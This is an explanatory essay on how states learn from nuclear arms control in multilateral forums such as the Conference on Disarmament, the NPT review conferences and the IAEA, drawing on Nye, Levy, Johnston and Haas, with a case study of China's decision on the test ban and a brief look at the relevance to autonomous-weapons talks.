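# Nuclear learning in multilateral forums: how states learn from arms control and what carries over to AI

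## Where do states discuss nuclear arms control, and who takes part?

Nuclear arms control is the practice by which states agree to limit the nuclear weapons they build, test, deploy or hand to others. Governments have discussed it in standing international bodies since January 1946, when the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the commission's six years of nearly fruitless debate over how far inspectors could go and what they could measure. The UN then dissolved the commission. Other forums followed, and some produced treaties that still bind most states.

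Scholars use the term nuclear learning when experience or new information changes what a state's officials believe about nuclear weapons or know how to do about them. Much of that experience comes from these forums. Diplomats in Geneva now also discuss weapons that rely on artificial intelligence, some of them under procedures familiar from nuclear diplomacy, and this has raised the question of how useful the nuclear experience is in other fields.

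### Limits, abolition and spread

Arms control in the narrow sense regulates the number, type and testing of weapons that states intend to keep. Disarmament means getting rid of one class of weapons or all of them. Non-proliferation means keeping weapons out of the hands of states that do not have them yet. The most important treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), combines non-proliferation and disarmament. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. All parties keep access to civilian nuclear energy.

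Talks also differ in who takes part. Washington and Moscow settled the size of their own arsenals in bilateral talks. Multilateral talks involve many states and usually aim for an agreement that any state may join.

In practice the two overlap. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the test ban of 1963, the NPT and the strategic arms agreements of 1972 were largely joint American and Soviet responses to shared worries, including a nuclear-armed West Germany and the spread of the bomb to newly independent states. The two governments reached the decisive compromise on the NPT in the second half of 1966. Moscow stopped asking for language that would ban NATO's nuclear sharing, under which allied crews train to deliver American weapons, and Washington quietly dropped its plan for a jointly crewed NATO missile fleet.

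The superpowers had already made the deal behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Drawing on the scholar Matthew Harries, Cameron argues that other states got Article VI, which requires parties to pursue disarmament negotiations but not to conclude them, and a recurring conference where states without nuclear weapons could keep making their case. Later treaties came out of both superpower talks and wider multilateral ones.

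| Year | Treaty | Talks | What it does, and its fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | US, USSR and Britain, then open to all | Bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
| 1968 | NPT | Multilateral, on a US-Soviet draft | Bars the spread of nuclear weapons; in force since 1970 |
| 1972 | SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Interim Agreement | Bilateral | Banned nationwide missile defences and froze missile launchers; the US left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
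| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Bilateral | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; ended in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Bilateral | Cut long-range arsenals, with detailed inspections; expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Multilateral | Bans all nuclear explosions; not in force |
| 2010 | New START | Bilateral | Capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side; expired in February 2026 |
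| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Multilateral | Bans the weapons outright for its parties; no nuclear-armed state has joined |

### The forums

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva exists to negotiate treaties, and the General Assembly recognised it in 1978 as the world's single multilateral forum for doing so. It succeeded a series of Geneva committees, the first of which had ten members in 1960. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, credits the CD and its predecessors with the NPT, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the comprehensive test ban. The CD has 65 members, including every state that possesses nuclear weapons (The Express Tribune, 2026). Other states may ask to take part, and 50 did in 2019. The CD meets for 24 weeks a year, and its presidency changes every four weeks.

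The Conference on Disarmament (CD) decides everything by consensus, including the annual programme of work it needs before negotiations can start. Its members disagree about what to negotiate first. Some want a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need), others a convention abolishing nuclear weapons, and others a binding promise that nuclear powers will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The CD has therefore negotiated no treaty since 1996. In a March 2022 decision, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), its members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse". The CD still meets, and in its annual report it reported holding 29 formal plenary meetings in 2025.

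The General Assembly's First Committee, in New York, deals with disarmament and international security. All UN members belong to it, and it often votes. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, report that at its eightieth session 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted went to a vote, and that delegates also voted on 160 separate paragraphs. Its resolutions are generally only recommendations. Their practical effect comes from the work they start, since the Assembly can convene a negotiating conference or commission a study.

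A group of governmental experts often carries out such a study. Governments nominate its members, typically 15 to 25 people. The group's formal role is to advise the UN Secretary-General, but Ebo and Prizeman, who both work for UNODA, observe that these groups have increasingly become negotiating forums in their own right, partly because the larger bodies are deadlocked. Every member must agree to any substantive recommendation, and in some cases one expert's objection has blocked a report.

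The NPT's 191 parties meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. Over about four weeks, they try to agree on a final document covering disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy. The rules allow a two-thirds majority to decide after a 48-hour pause and once the president judges that efforts to reach consensus have run out, but the parties have never adopted a decision this way. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

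The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is a working organisation with laboratories and inspectors. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has 181 member states (as of December 2025) and about 2,500 employees, according to ABC 17 News. All members meet once a year in the General Conference. Under the *IAEA statute* (2026 reprint), each member has one vote there, and a few important decisions, such as amending the statute, need a two-thirds majority.

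A smaller Board of Governors, which meets five times a year, holds most of the power. The General Conference elects some of its members, and filled 11 of the 35 seats in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The outgoing Board designates the rest, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the governments that know most about the subject rarely leave. India's delegate warned in 1956 that such an arrangement would produce "a colonial situation" in the atomic age.

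Mayhew's history of the Board describes a small case of procedural learning. The negotiators of the 1950s had an unwritten understanding that one of three floating seats would go to Africa and the Middle East. Morocco, the region's candidate for that seat, lost at the first election in 1957. Members then wrote regional quotas into the statute, in an amendment that took effect in 1963.

The Board votes when it cannot reach consensus. On 9 September 2026 it decided by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and any one of them could have blocked the decision under a consensus rule. A Board majority cannot ensure action by the Security Council, however, because Russia and China, which had condemned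 the resolution, hold vetoes there.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict or ban weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It does not cover nuclear arms, but it matters here because states chose it as the place to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. The CCW body that handles autonomous weapons is also called a "group of governmental experts", although any party may attend. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties' conference in November 2026 could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding law, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to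 American and Russian opposition.

### What one objection does

Consensus in these forums means that no state formally objects, which is a weaker requirement than unanimity. A government that dislikes much of a text can still let it pass and record its complaints afterwards. However, any participant can block a decision by formally objecting.

At the 2022 NPT review conference, delegations spent four weeks on a final document, and on the last day Russia blocked it by refusing to accept its language on Ukraine. The whole document was lost, including the parts Russia did not dispute. The treaty and its obligations remained in force, but the parties had no new shared text. Diplomats treat wording that has once won consensus as "agreed language", which they can reuse in the next document without renegotiating it. The last NPT final document to supply any dates from 2010, and Ebo and Prizeman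 note that states now reject much of the older nuclear wording as out of date, so diplomats have less agreed language to reuse.

Mexico has complained in the First Committee that consensus has become a veto for a few. Ebo and Prizeman describe a subtler problem. When one delegation objects, others who share its view can keep quiet, and nobody finds out how wide the opposition is. This seems a serious defect in a forum that is supposed to teach states about one another's positions.

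Defenders of the consensus rule argue that disarmament needs the consent of the states that have the weapons. States have twice bypassed the rule to adopt major nuclear treaties, and the results give this argument some support. In 1996, when the CD could not adopt the comprehensive test ban it had negotiated, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote, with India against. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and India is one of several that have not ratified it. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, but none of the nuclear-weapon states had taken part in the negotiations.

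But the 1996 vote did save a finished text, and states used it to set up an organisation and a worldwide network of monitoring stations, both of which still operate. Ebo and Prizeman sensibly suggest that rules about who may possess nuclear weapons need the possessors' agreement, while broad support might be enough for humanitarian norms on the conduct of war. They also point out that states seek consensus as much out of habit as because the rules require it. States adopted the 2017 treaty by vote, but its parties have made every decision at their own meetings by consensus.

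### Who is in the room

Career diplomats lead nearly every delegation. They know the rules of procedure, the history of contested phrases, and how far their own and other governments will compromise. Much of their work is drafting. Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, who presided over the 2026 NPT conference, went through four versions of its final document and told delegates, "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy." Diplomats also consult each other informally. When Pakistan took over the CD's presidency in August 2026, its ambassador started by meeting the year's earlier presidents and the regional groups, The Express Tribune reports.

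Military officers know how forces operate, so they can judge what a state would give up under a proposed limit and which facts it can safely disclose. Scientists from weapons laboratories know how warheads and nuclear materials behave, so they can judge what an instrument could detect and how someone might fool it. Their knowledge matters because the dangerous properties of a weapon are often hard to count. In 1985, as Cameron recounts, the strategist Thomas Schelling complained that the superpowers were haggling over numbers of weapons while neglecting accuracy, readiness and speed of delivery, which might tempt one side to strike first. Large states can send officers and scientists to Geneva or Vienna, but a small mission may have one diplomat covering several forums at once.

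Secretariats are the permanent staff. UNODA officials serve the CD, the IAEA has its inspectors and analysts, and the test-ban organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring network. These people remember what happened in earlier talks and carry that knowledge from one forum to another. Before writing on consensus, for example, Prizeman worked for a campaigning organisation and then supported the First Committee, the NPT review process, a group of experts on ammunition and five years of UN talks on cybersecurity.

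The different professions also meet outside the formal sessions. *Multilateral Diplomacy and Nuclear Governance in an Era of Rapid Global Change* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training centre, describes a workshop that more than 60 people attended in Vienna in March 2026. Senior diplomats, staff of the IAEA, the test-ban organisation and UNODA, and a few independent experts met to prepare for the NPT conference. They also received a briefing on what AI might mean for nuclear security and verification.

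Campaigners and humanitarian organisations have no vote, but they do keep records. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, collects the CD's key documents and membership lists. During the CCW conference of November 2026, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a running count of governments in favour of a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a recognised role in the law of war, brings legal expertise and experience of what weapons do to people. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it pressed governments that same week to preserve human control over the use of force.

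## What counts as learning by a state, and how can it be told from bargaining?

A state learns when its policy changes because its officials' beliefs or skills have changed. Governments in these forums often change their positions, but usually through bargaining, because they get something in return. The superpowers' 1966 compromise on the NPT, for instance, did not require either side to think differently about nuclear weapons. Learning and bargaining may look the same to an outsider, since either can lead a state to sign a treaty it used to denounce.

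Whether a state learned or bargained matters most after it signs an agreement. A government that signed for a reward may gradually abandon the agreement once the reward stops, while one whose views have changed has its own reasons to stay.

### Nye's five areas

The usual starting point is the political scientist Joseph Nye's article *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). Nye thought changes in belief helped explain relations between the superpowers, which scholars at the time mostly explained by power and self-interest alone. He also thought these changes both shaped and grew out of "regimes", the sets of rules and procedures that states accept in a particular field.

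Joseph Nye distinguished simple from complex learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to find better ways to pursue a goal it already has. In complex learning, it recognises that its goals conflict, or that its means are defeating its ends, and changes its priorities. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön had earlier drawn a similar distinction for organisations, between "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning. They illustrated single-loop learning with a thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room gets too cold but cannot assess whether the chosen temperature is sensible.

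Suppose a government discovers that enemy missiles have become accurate enough to destroy its own in their silos. Reinforcing the silos would be simple learning. It would be complex learning if the government concluded that threatening the other side's silos is also a mistake, because a frightened opponent may fire early, and gave up a capability it used to want.

Nye looked for learning of both kinds in five areas, and found different amounts in each.

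The two governments came to agree on most of the physical facts about the weapons' destructive power. It was harder to agree on what followed from those facts, even within one country. In 1946, two Americans published books on the atomic bomb. Bernard Brodie concluded that armed forces must from now on exist to prevent wars, while William Borden concluded that they must prepare to fight a nuclear one. Soviet officers were still arguing about this in 1965, in an exchange that Nye cites. General Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could serve as an instrument of politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin replied that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament".

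Control problems are the ways a war might start through accident, confusion or an unauthorised launch. Both sides learned a good deal about these problems, partly together. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the Kremlin and the White House took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link, the hot line. American officials also talked openly about the electronic locks on their warheads, hoping Moscow would install its own. In 1972 the two governments reached an agreement on incidents between warships at sea.

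The two powers also had strong shared knowledge about proliferation. In the 1950s both had spread nuclear technology, the United States by exporting civilian reactors and the Soviet Union by helping China's weapons programme. Both later decided this was dangerous. They drafted the NPT together, and in the 1970s they joined other exporters in setting common rules for nuclear sales.

The record is more mixed on arms race stability, which concerns whether a new weapon makes a country safer once its rival has responded. The 1972 treaty on missile defence suggests that both governments had accepted part of the argument that it may not. Yet in the same years both were fitting several warheads to each missile, although a US Senate committee had called in March 1970 for a halt to the tests.

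The two sides agreed least about deterrent force structure, the forces a country needs to deter an attack. Each learned to protect its missiles, sometimes by watching the other. A Pentagon official told Nye that the US Air Force decided it might be safe to keep rail-mobile missiles in garrison after it saw the Soviets do so with their SS-24. This is simple learning, and it doesn't show whether the two governments agreed on what the missiles were for.

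Nye had little evidence about the Soviet side because Moscow's archives were closed. In his notes, he cites conversations with Soviet academicians in 1984 and 1986, a defector's memoirs, and interviews with American officials. He also cites Colin Gray, a strategist who doubted that the Soviets had learned much.

### Wrong lessons, and lessons without effect

Jack Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, reviewed a large and untidy literature. He defined learning as a change in beliefs, in confidence in those beliefs, or in skills and procedures, resulting from observing and interpreting experience. His definition omits two elements that other scholars had included.

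Levy does not require a new belief to be true for it to count as learning. He objected to Lloyd Etheredge's view, which tied learning to greater accuracy and effectiveness, because false lessons also change policy, and scholars want to explain changes of policy. His examples show how loosely a lesson may fit the evidence. American presidents from Truman to George H. W. Bush invoked Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938, in crises as different as Korea, Cuba and the Persian Gulf. The memory of Britain seizing neutral Denmark's fleet at Copenhagen in 1807 influenced German decisions for a century.

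Levy seems right that learning need not be accurate. If it did, a historian would have to know the correct lesson of a nuclear crisis before deciding whether anybody had learned from it, and on many nuclear questions nobody knows the correct lesson. But under his definition, we can't assume that more learning means less danger.

The definition does not require a change of policy either. An official may learn something and be overruled, and a policy may change without anyone learning anything, because the budget ran out or an ally insisted. A new policy is therefore not enough by itself to show learning, though it is what outsiders can see most easily.

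Levy also distinguished beliefs about cause and effect from beliefs about a particular situation, such as what another government intends. A minister who concludes that Pakistan is building a bomb has learned something about Pakistan, but may not have changed any of his views about nuclear exports.

Some learning is hard to distinguish from adaptation, where behaviour responds to new incentives but the underlying beliefs stay the same. Economists often model learning as Bayesian updating, in which a leader gives each possibility a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Levy pointed out that in such a model, two leaders who start with the same estimates and see the same events must reach the same conclusions, so the events alone explain the result. He put this kind of updating closer to adaptation. Beliefs become worth studying as a cause when people draw different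 conclusions from the same events, as Brodie and Borden did.

### From a person's belief to a state's policy

States have no minds, so only people can literally learn. Levy described learning by organisations as a series of steps. Events give people new information, some people change their beliefs, and they then try to change the organisation's routines (its rules, procedures, strategies and technologies). If they succeed, the organisation behaves differently, which leads to new events. Any of these steps can fail. Etheredge, whom Levy cites, thought the US government learned little from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 partly because subordinates put themselves at risk by telling the truth.

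Nye recognised that power determines whose learning counts, having seen this when he ran President Carter's non-proliferation policy. In many countries, a small group in the nuclear energy ministry, close to the industry, decided what the government thought about plutonium. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), he explained that Washington proposed a large international study of the nuclear fuel cycle to get foreign ministries and presidents' offices involved. He wanted other people within those governments to start thinking about plutonium, though he did not expect the participants to adopt the American view.

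Political systems differ in how easily a new idea can become policy. *Back from the Brink* (2011), an undergraduate thesis by Stephen Weil that is a useful guide to this literature, describes a trade-off. Where power is concentrated, an idea that interests the leader can become policy at once, but the leader may not listen to new ideas. Dan Reiter, whom Weil cites, used Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that democracies should learn more often. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and the figure rises as the group grows. But officials who read the same intelligence reports and want promotion from the same minister do not judge independently, as the theorem requires.

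Networks of experts can carry ideas into several governments at once. Jeffrey Knopf argued in *The Importance of International Learning* (2003) that learning between states should be treated as distinct from learning within one state. He studied it because of the old dispute over whether, in words Weil quotes, "it is possible to make progress in reducing the amount of armed conflict". It matters to that dispute whether rivals come to share an understanding, because each may learn a great deal separately and still leave the relationship more dangerous.

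The Cuban missile crisis led to both shared and one-sided conclusions. The hot line came from a worry both governments had. But the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov also told an American negotiator, John McCloy, that Washington would never be able to do this to Moscow again, and a large Soviet missile build-up followed. The build-up would count as learning in a study of Soviet policy alone, but not as international learning under Knopf's definition, because the Americans had drawn no such conclusion.

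Multilateral forums are especially relevant here because they present many governments with the same information. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on the four Nuclear Security Summits held between 2010 and 2016, Amandeep Gill (2020) builds on Nye's article to treat the summits as a forum for learning about nuclear terrorism.

### What evidence would settle it?

To show that a state has learned, a researcher has to identify who believed what at the start, which experience or information changed their minds, and how those people came to influence policy. If officials adopted the new belief only after the government had changed course, they were probably justifying a decision made for other reasons.

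The claim also has to beat its rivals, and each of them calls for different evidence.

| Rival explanation | What happened, if it is right | What would favour learning instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Rewards or penalties changed and behaviour followed | Officials keep the policy after the reward or penalty has gone |
| Changed power | The state grew strong enough to afford limits, or too weak to refuse them | Officials argue for the limits before the balance shifts |
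| Change of leaders | New people arrived with beliefs they had long held | The same people change their minds |
| Tactical talk | Public language changed, but plans and spending did not | Private papers, budgets and deployments change as well |

None of these is decisive alone. A policy can continue through inertia after its reward ends. A new leader may bring learning to the top, if that leader formed the new beliefs from experience at lower levels, so a historian has to look back to when the leader formed them.

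Talk is the weakest evidence of learning. Khrushchev often presented "peaceful coexistence" as a tool for defeating capitalism. The encyclopaedia article *Arms Control* contrasts him with Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped Soviet underground tests from 1985 to 1987 and let American scientists bring seismic equipment into the country. Gorbachev also had propaganda reasons for doing this, but it meant giving up tests and secrecy.

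A small case from the 1970s shows how the test works. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel and can therefore supply material for bombs. The Nixon and Ford administrations objected without success, and French officials told Carter's officials that cancelling would ruin France's reputation as a reliable exporter. At a meeting in Paris around July 1977, Nye presented intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a weapon. As he recalled in the 1987 interview, a key French official answered, "If this is true, we'll have to change our position." France withdrew from the deal the following year.

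Nye concluded that information, not pressure, had changed the French position. The timing supports him, since American pressure had begun years earlier and the evidence about Pakistan was new. If he is right, this was simple learning, because France still wanted to export nuclear technology without spreading the bomb and had changed its mind only about one customer. But Nye delivered the intelligence himself and had good reason to remember it as persuasive, so French cabinet papers would be better evidence than his account.

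Weil applied the test to a much larger subject, Khrushchev's policy from 1955 to 1963. He classed Soviet behaviour towards the United States in each year as coercive or accommodating, and compared the pattern with the predictions of different theories. Three of the theories relied on factors other than learning: the nuclear balance, Soviet domestic politics, and the quarrel with China. He concluded that leaders are most likely to learn after a single "formative event", which in this case was the Cuban missile crisis, less than a year before the test ban of 1963.

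Weil acknowledged the difficulties. In 1958 Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin while his negotiators were being quite accommodating about a test ban, so no single label describes Soviet behaviour that year. A shift from threats to concessions might also be adaptation rather than learning. To rule that out, Weil searched memoirs and Soviet records for signs of what Khrushchev believed. The Cuban missile crisis is still a hard case, because it both frightened Khrushchev and exposed how far behind the Soviet Union was in long-range missiles. Learning and weakness would both have pushed him towards a deal.

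### China and the test ban

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked the same question about China in his January 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation*. Under Mao, China had dismissed arms control as a fraud by the superpowers. It joined the Geneva disarmament talks in 1980, the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992. It also developed a community of arms control specialists in its ministries, weapons laboratories and universities.

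Johnston leaned towards adaptation. Chinese officials had become more active and more skilled, but most still saw security as a contest in which each state must rely on itself, and they preferred agreements that required China to give up little. In a second 1996 article, on China's nuclear forces, Johnston judged that Chinese preferences on arms control would stay "relatively fixed or constant" for the foreseeable future.

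In September of that year China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which was much harder to reconcile with a policy of accepting commitments that demanded little. Bates Gill and Evan Medeiros (2000) point out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China had never before agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand and had the money and computers to maintain its warheads without any more.

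Gill and Medeiros reconstructed the debate inside the Chinese government, partly from interviews in Beijing. The armed forces and the weapons laboratories said that China was not technically ready for a treaty, though they did not oppose one in principle. They feared that American missile defences would one day leave China's small arsenal unable to retaliate. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a treaty would help keep the international environment peaceful while the economy grew. It also hoped that signing would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. The leadership sided with the ministry.

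A change of leaders is fairly easy to rule out as an explanation, because Jiang Zemin led the party throughout the negotiations and the same foreign minister served under him. The explanation that China changed only its rhetoric also fits poorly, since China announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in July 1996 and has declared no test since.

Incentives are a much stronger candidate explanation. Japan suspended grant aid to China after a Chinese test in May 1995, and in August it froze grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought Beijing called off a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Kazakhstan and other neighbours protested about the effects of the test site. When France finished its last test series in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and the treaty was almost complete. Japan announced in March 1997 that it would restore the grants.

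Some evidence also supports changed power as an explanation. China tested six times in the 25 months between June 1994 and July 1996, about double its usual rate. Meanwhile its negotiators slowed the talks by holding out for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and objecting to the inspection procedures. In early June 1996 Beijing announced that it would stop after one more test, and shortly afterwards gave way on its main objections. This looks very much like a government buying time to finish its work. Gill and Medeiros add that China may have been further ahead than Western analysts assumed, since its government said in 1999 that it had mastered the design of neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If the laboratories already had most of what they needed, the treaty was less of a sacrifice than it appeared.

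Gill and Medeiros therefore attributed the decision, which followed a hard internal fight, largely to outside pressure and concern for China's image. They noted that the reasons in the public record are framed in terms of national interest, with little sign of a new belief in cooperative security. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because officials trying to win over reluctant generals would have talked about the national interest whatever they privately believed.

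Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, studied how Chinese diplomats behaved in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000, and concluded that contact with other delegations had led China to accept commitments that material interests alone did not explain. He described three processes: mimicking, in which newcomers copy a forum's habits to get by in it; social influence, in which they go along with the group to win approval or avoid shame; and persuasion, in which they sometimes come to agree with the group. He saw mimicking in China's early years at the Conference on Disarmament, and social influence in its decision on the test ban.

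This led Johnston away from explaining state behavior as cold calculation, but it falls short of showing that states learned. A government that signs to avoid standing alone is responding to an incentive, even if the incentive is avoiding embarrassment rather than gaining money. Of the three, only persuasion requires anyone to change their beliefs about security. Mimicking does teach skills, though, which counts to some extent under the definition of nuclear learning.

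Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, gave more weight to American influence, arguing that American rewards and penalties did more than anything else to restrain Chinese exports of nuclear and missile technology. The United States pressed China hard on both, with sanctions and offers of trade. Beijing changed its nuclear exports a great deal and became an advocate of the rules, but it changed its missile exports much less and kept selling parts and know-how to Pakistan and Iran. Medeiros attributes pressure's greater effect on nuclear exports partly to belief, since Chinese officials had come to accept the case against spreading nuclear weapons but not the case against spreading missiles.

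He also found that Beijing regarded some of its promises as political and tied them to the state of its relations with Washington, which is characteristic of bargaining. Gill and Medeiros report that after the October 1997 summit, American officials announced that Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran would end, but the official Chinese position was that the sale of two power reactors was "suspended".

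The evidence for learning is strongest in the expert community. In 1997, while the rest of the bureaucracy was shrinking, China's Foreign Ministry set up an arms control department with separate divisions for nuclear issues, chemical and biological weapons, conventional arms and missiles, and research. Medeiros credits American diplomacy with helping this community develop, so pressure meant to secure a bargain also produced people who understood the subject. This fits Levy's chain from individuals with new knowledge to an office with new routines. It is less clear what the specialists believed. In 1994 Zou Yunhua, a Chinese officer who served with the delegation in Geneva, called a comprehensive test ban "an inevitable development". The forecast was good, but it doesn't show whether Zou thought a ban was wise.

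Later writers have mostly found that the deeper beliefs survived. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) traces the differences between China and the United States to their assumptions about security. China has tended to value declarations of intent and self-restraint, while the United States has tended to value numerical limits and detailed verification. Judging how much China has learned by how closely its officials sound like American ones can therefore be misleading.

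In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025), Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes a Chinese arms control tradition that puts building up the country's forces, and keeping them secret, ahead of reassuring others. The test ban helped form this tradition. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025), he explains that Beijing saw the nuclear powers run all the tests they needed and then write rules for everybody else, and that the treaty froze the gap in testing experience. Wu credits four decades of unofficial and semi-official dialogue with training young Chinese scholars and giving missile force officers some practice in international discussion, but he writes that China still needs to change its core beliefs.

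So the treaty may have confirmed many Chinese strategists' belief that arms control is a device for holding China down, even though from outside it looks like China's great step towards cooperation. This would also count as learning under Levy's definition.

Beijing itself claims no change. Its November 2025 white paper, as printed in China Daily, calls China's nuclear policy the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear-weapon state. Governments rarely like to admit that they were wrong, so official statements are poor evidence of whether a state has learned.

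China's arsenal has grown from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, according to estimates Wu cites. He thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to see a shared interest in reducing nuclear risks until they are confident that their forces could survive a first strike. Robert Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, takes up this argument and suggests that the build-up might open the way to talks. It might, but it would then be very hard to tell whether greater strength or learning had led China to them. If Beijing starts giving notice of its missile launches once its new silos are full, greater strength will explain the change about as well as learning does. Better evidence of learning would be Chinese officers arguing among themselves that secrecy endangers China too, and continuing to do so while the United States builds new missile defences.

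## How do experts' ideas reach governments?

The arms control specialists who appeared in China's ministries and laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s had American and Soviet predecessors. During the 1960s, a small number of scientists and strategists, most of whom had no authority over policy, argued that two enemies might both be safer without missile defences. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which largely followed this reasoning. Scholars still disagree about how much the experts influenced it.

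### What makes experts a community

Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a journal issue on experts and international policy, gives the usual definition of an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that motivate them to act. They agree about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help. They also use the same tests of whether a claim is valid, and work on a common set of problems, presumably because they believe this will make people better off.

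Experts need more than shared training to form what Haas calls an epistemic community. Two physicists can trust the same equations and disagree completely about whether to build a missile defence. Haas deliberately excluded groups whose members share only a faith in scientific method.

Governments turn to these experts when they are uncertain, by which Haas meant that success depends on what other states choose and nobody can fully estimate the consequences. A minister in that position needs someone to explain how the process works and what would probably follow from each choice, not just raw data or a guess about the other side's intentions. Often he asks only when there is a crisis. The experts' influence lasts longer if some of them get jobs in ministries and international secretariats.

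Haas did not think experts usually get their way. Earlier studies had found that science advisers in the United States had a slight and short-lived effect on policy, and he accepted that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. He also noted that a shared belief held with good intentions can do serious harm, citing Stephen Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War.

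### The case against defending cities

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), an article in the same journal issue, applied the approach to nuclear arms control. In his model, borrowed from evolution, people produce new ideas, politics selects some of them, and governments retain those and spread them to other countries. His account begins with an American community of experts.

In the 1950s most official proposals were for disarmament, often on a scale that neither superpower expected to see. In late 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, but could not agree on the subject. The Americans wanted to talk about ways of observing forces, and the Soviets about political steps such as withdrawing troops. Over the next three years, analysts at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US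 Air Force, developed a different approach. They held a summer study near Boston in 1960, and that autumn the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined arms control as all forms of "military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for (quoted in McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*).

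By this definition, weapons are judged by whether they give anyone a reason to fire first, so fewer are not always better. An example with invented numbers shows how the argument applied to missile defence. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 per cent of the other's. The victim would still have 100, enough to wreck the attacker's cities, so neither has a reason to attack. Now give each country a defence that can shoot down 100 warheads. It would hardly matter against a full strike of 1,000, because 900 would get through, but it could stop all 100 that survive a surprise attack. The defence is therefore worth most to the country that fires first, and in a crisis each government knows that the other can work this out too. In calmer times, each would add warheads to get through the other's defence, which the strategists expected to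 cost less than adding interceptors.

A country might therefore be safer if it left its cities exposed and protected its missiles. This was a strange idea for a government to accept, and nobody could check it against experience, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Adler thinks this gave experts a chance to influence policy. Leaders based their expectations of nuclear war on abstract models, which were technical enough that specialists had to build them. Levy's definition of learning starts from experience, but these officials were learning from hypothetical wars.

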